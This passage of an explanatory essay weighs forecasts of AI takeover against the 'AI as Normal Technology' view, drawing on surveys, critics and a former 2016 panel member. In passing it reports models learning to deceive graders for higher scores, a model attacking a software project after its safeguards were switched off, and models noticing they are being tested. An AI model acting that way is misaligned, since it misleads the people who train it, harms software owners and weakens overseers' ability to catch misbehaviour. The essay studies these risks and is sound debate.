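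Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, went further in November. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (November 2026). His worry starts with training, which rewards a model for a high score. People can only hope that a high score means the model was helpful. As models become more capable, they find more ways to score well without doing what people wanted, and they may learn that deceiving the grader raises their score. His three years end in November 2029, within the period in which the 2016 panel had thought an AI takeover was not worth concern.

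Surveys are a better guide to the field than these views of a few prominent people. The senior researchers in Etzioni's 2016 survey were right not to expect superintelligence within ten years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a striking change from 2016, when most machine-learning researchers in another survey thought work on AI's long-term risks was less valuable than work on the field's other problems.

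The two results are not directly comparable, because one is about research priorities and the other about policy. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want a few more months of testing with those who want development to end. Someone could favour slowing down because of lost jobs or cyberattacks, without expecting a takeover. Worried people may also be more likely to answer such a survey, just as sceptics may have avoided Müller and Bostrom's. The result is evidence of widespread unease among researchers, but it does not measure how likely they think a catastrophe is.

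Ball, a science writer, thinks the public should not simply defer to such people. He says the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity, and has profited from the idea that only its own geniuses understand what they are making. He complains that hardly anyone asked what Coxon's and Hubinger's claims were based on. That complaint is fair, and it applies equally to the 2016 panel, which asked readers to trust its expertise when it called superhuman robots probably impossible. Ball's account of where the fear comes from is weaker, because Bostrom and Russell made their case from universities, and Ball himself traces the warnings back to Bostrom's book. Whether a company's model attacked someone's software also doesn't depend on the company's motives.

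Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They argue that the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products and people's adoption of those products can each only move so fast. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but hospitals, schools and firms take far longer to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, which gives institutions time to adapt.

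They also think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that more and more of people's work will consist of controlling it. They regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent. They warn that if AI turns out to be normal, drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm, because the real problems would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

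This argument spells out reasons the 2016 report could have given for its expectations, and the record in transportation and education supports much of it. Waymo had a public driverless service in 2020 and was still dealing with problems involving roadworks and regulators six years later. Students in Tennessee had an AI tutor but mostly did not use it. A forecast based only on what AI could do would have overestimated its effects in both areas.

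Slow adoption gives less protection against misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5 could attack a software project once it had an internet connection and a task, without a school board or regulator having to adopt it first. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the institute had deliberately switched off safeguards, and that people caught the behaviour, investigated it and published what they found, which is roughly how control of a normal technology should work. That answer is reasonable for an incident that caused no harm, but it depends on people continuing to notice such incidents in time, which is less certain because newer models tend to remark that they are being tested.

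The two camps may also disagree less about probabilities than their language suggests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes what its two authors see as the median outcome and does not try to quantify the alternatives. Someone could agree that the most likely future is slow and manageable and still accept Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction. Christiano's "high risk" within three years is harder to reconcile with the essay's view. The practical dispute is over how much to spend, and how much progress to delay, to guard against an outcome that may be unlikely.

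At least one member of the 2016 panel, Stone, has changed his position. In 2018, Grosz and Stone restated the report's outlook that AI would greatly improve daily life but also create "profound societal and ethical challenges". By 2024, Stone was calling for research on "irrevocable losses of human control". He did not predict such losses, so he could still believe that the threat was not imminent in 2016, but he no longer treated that as a reason to leave the subject out.
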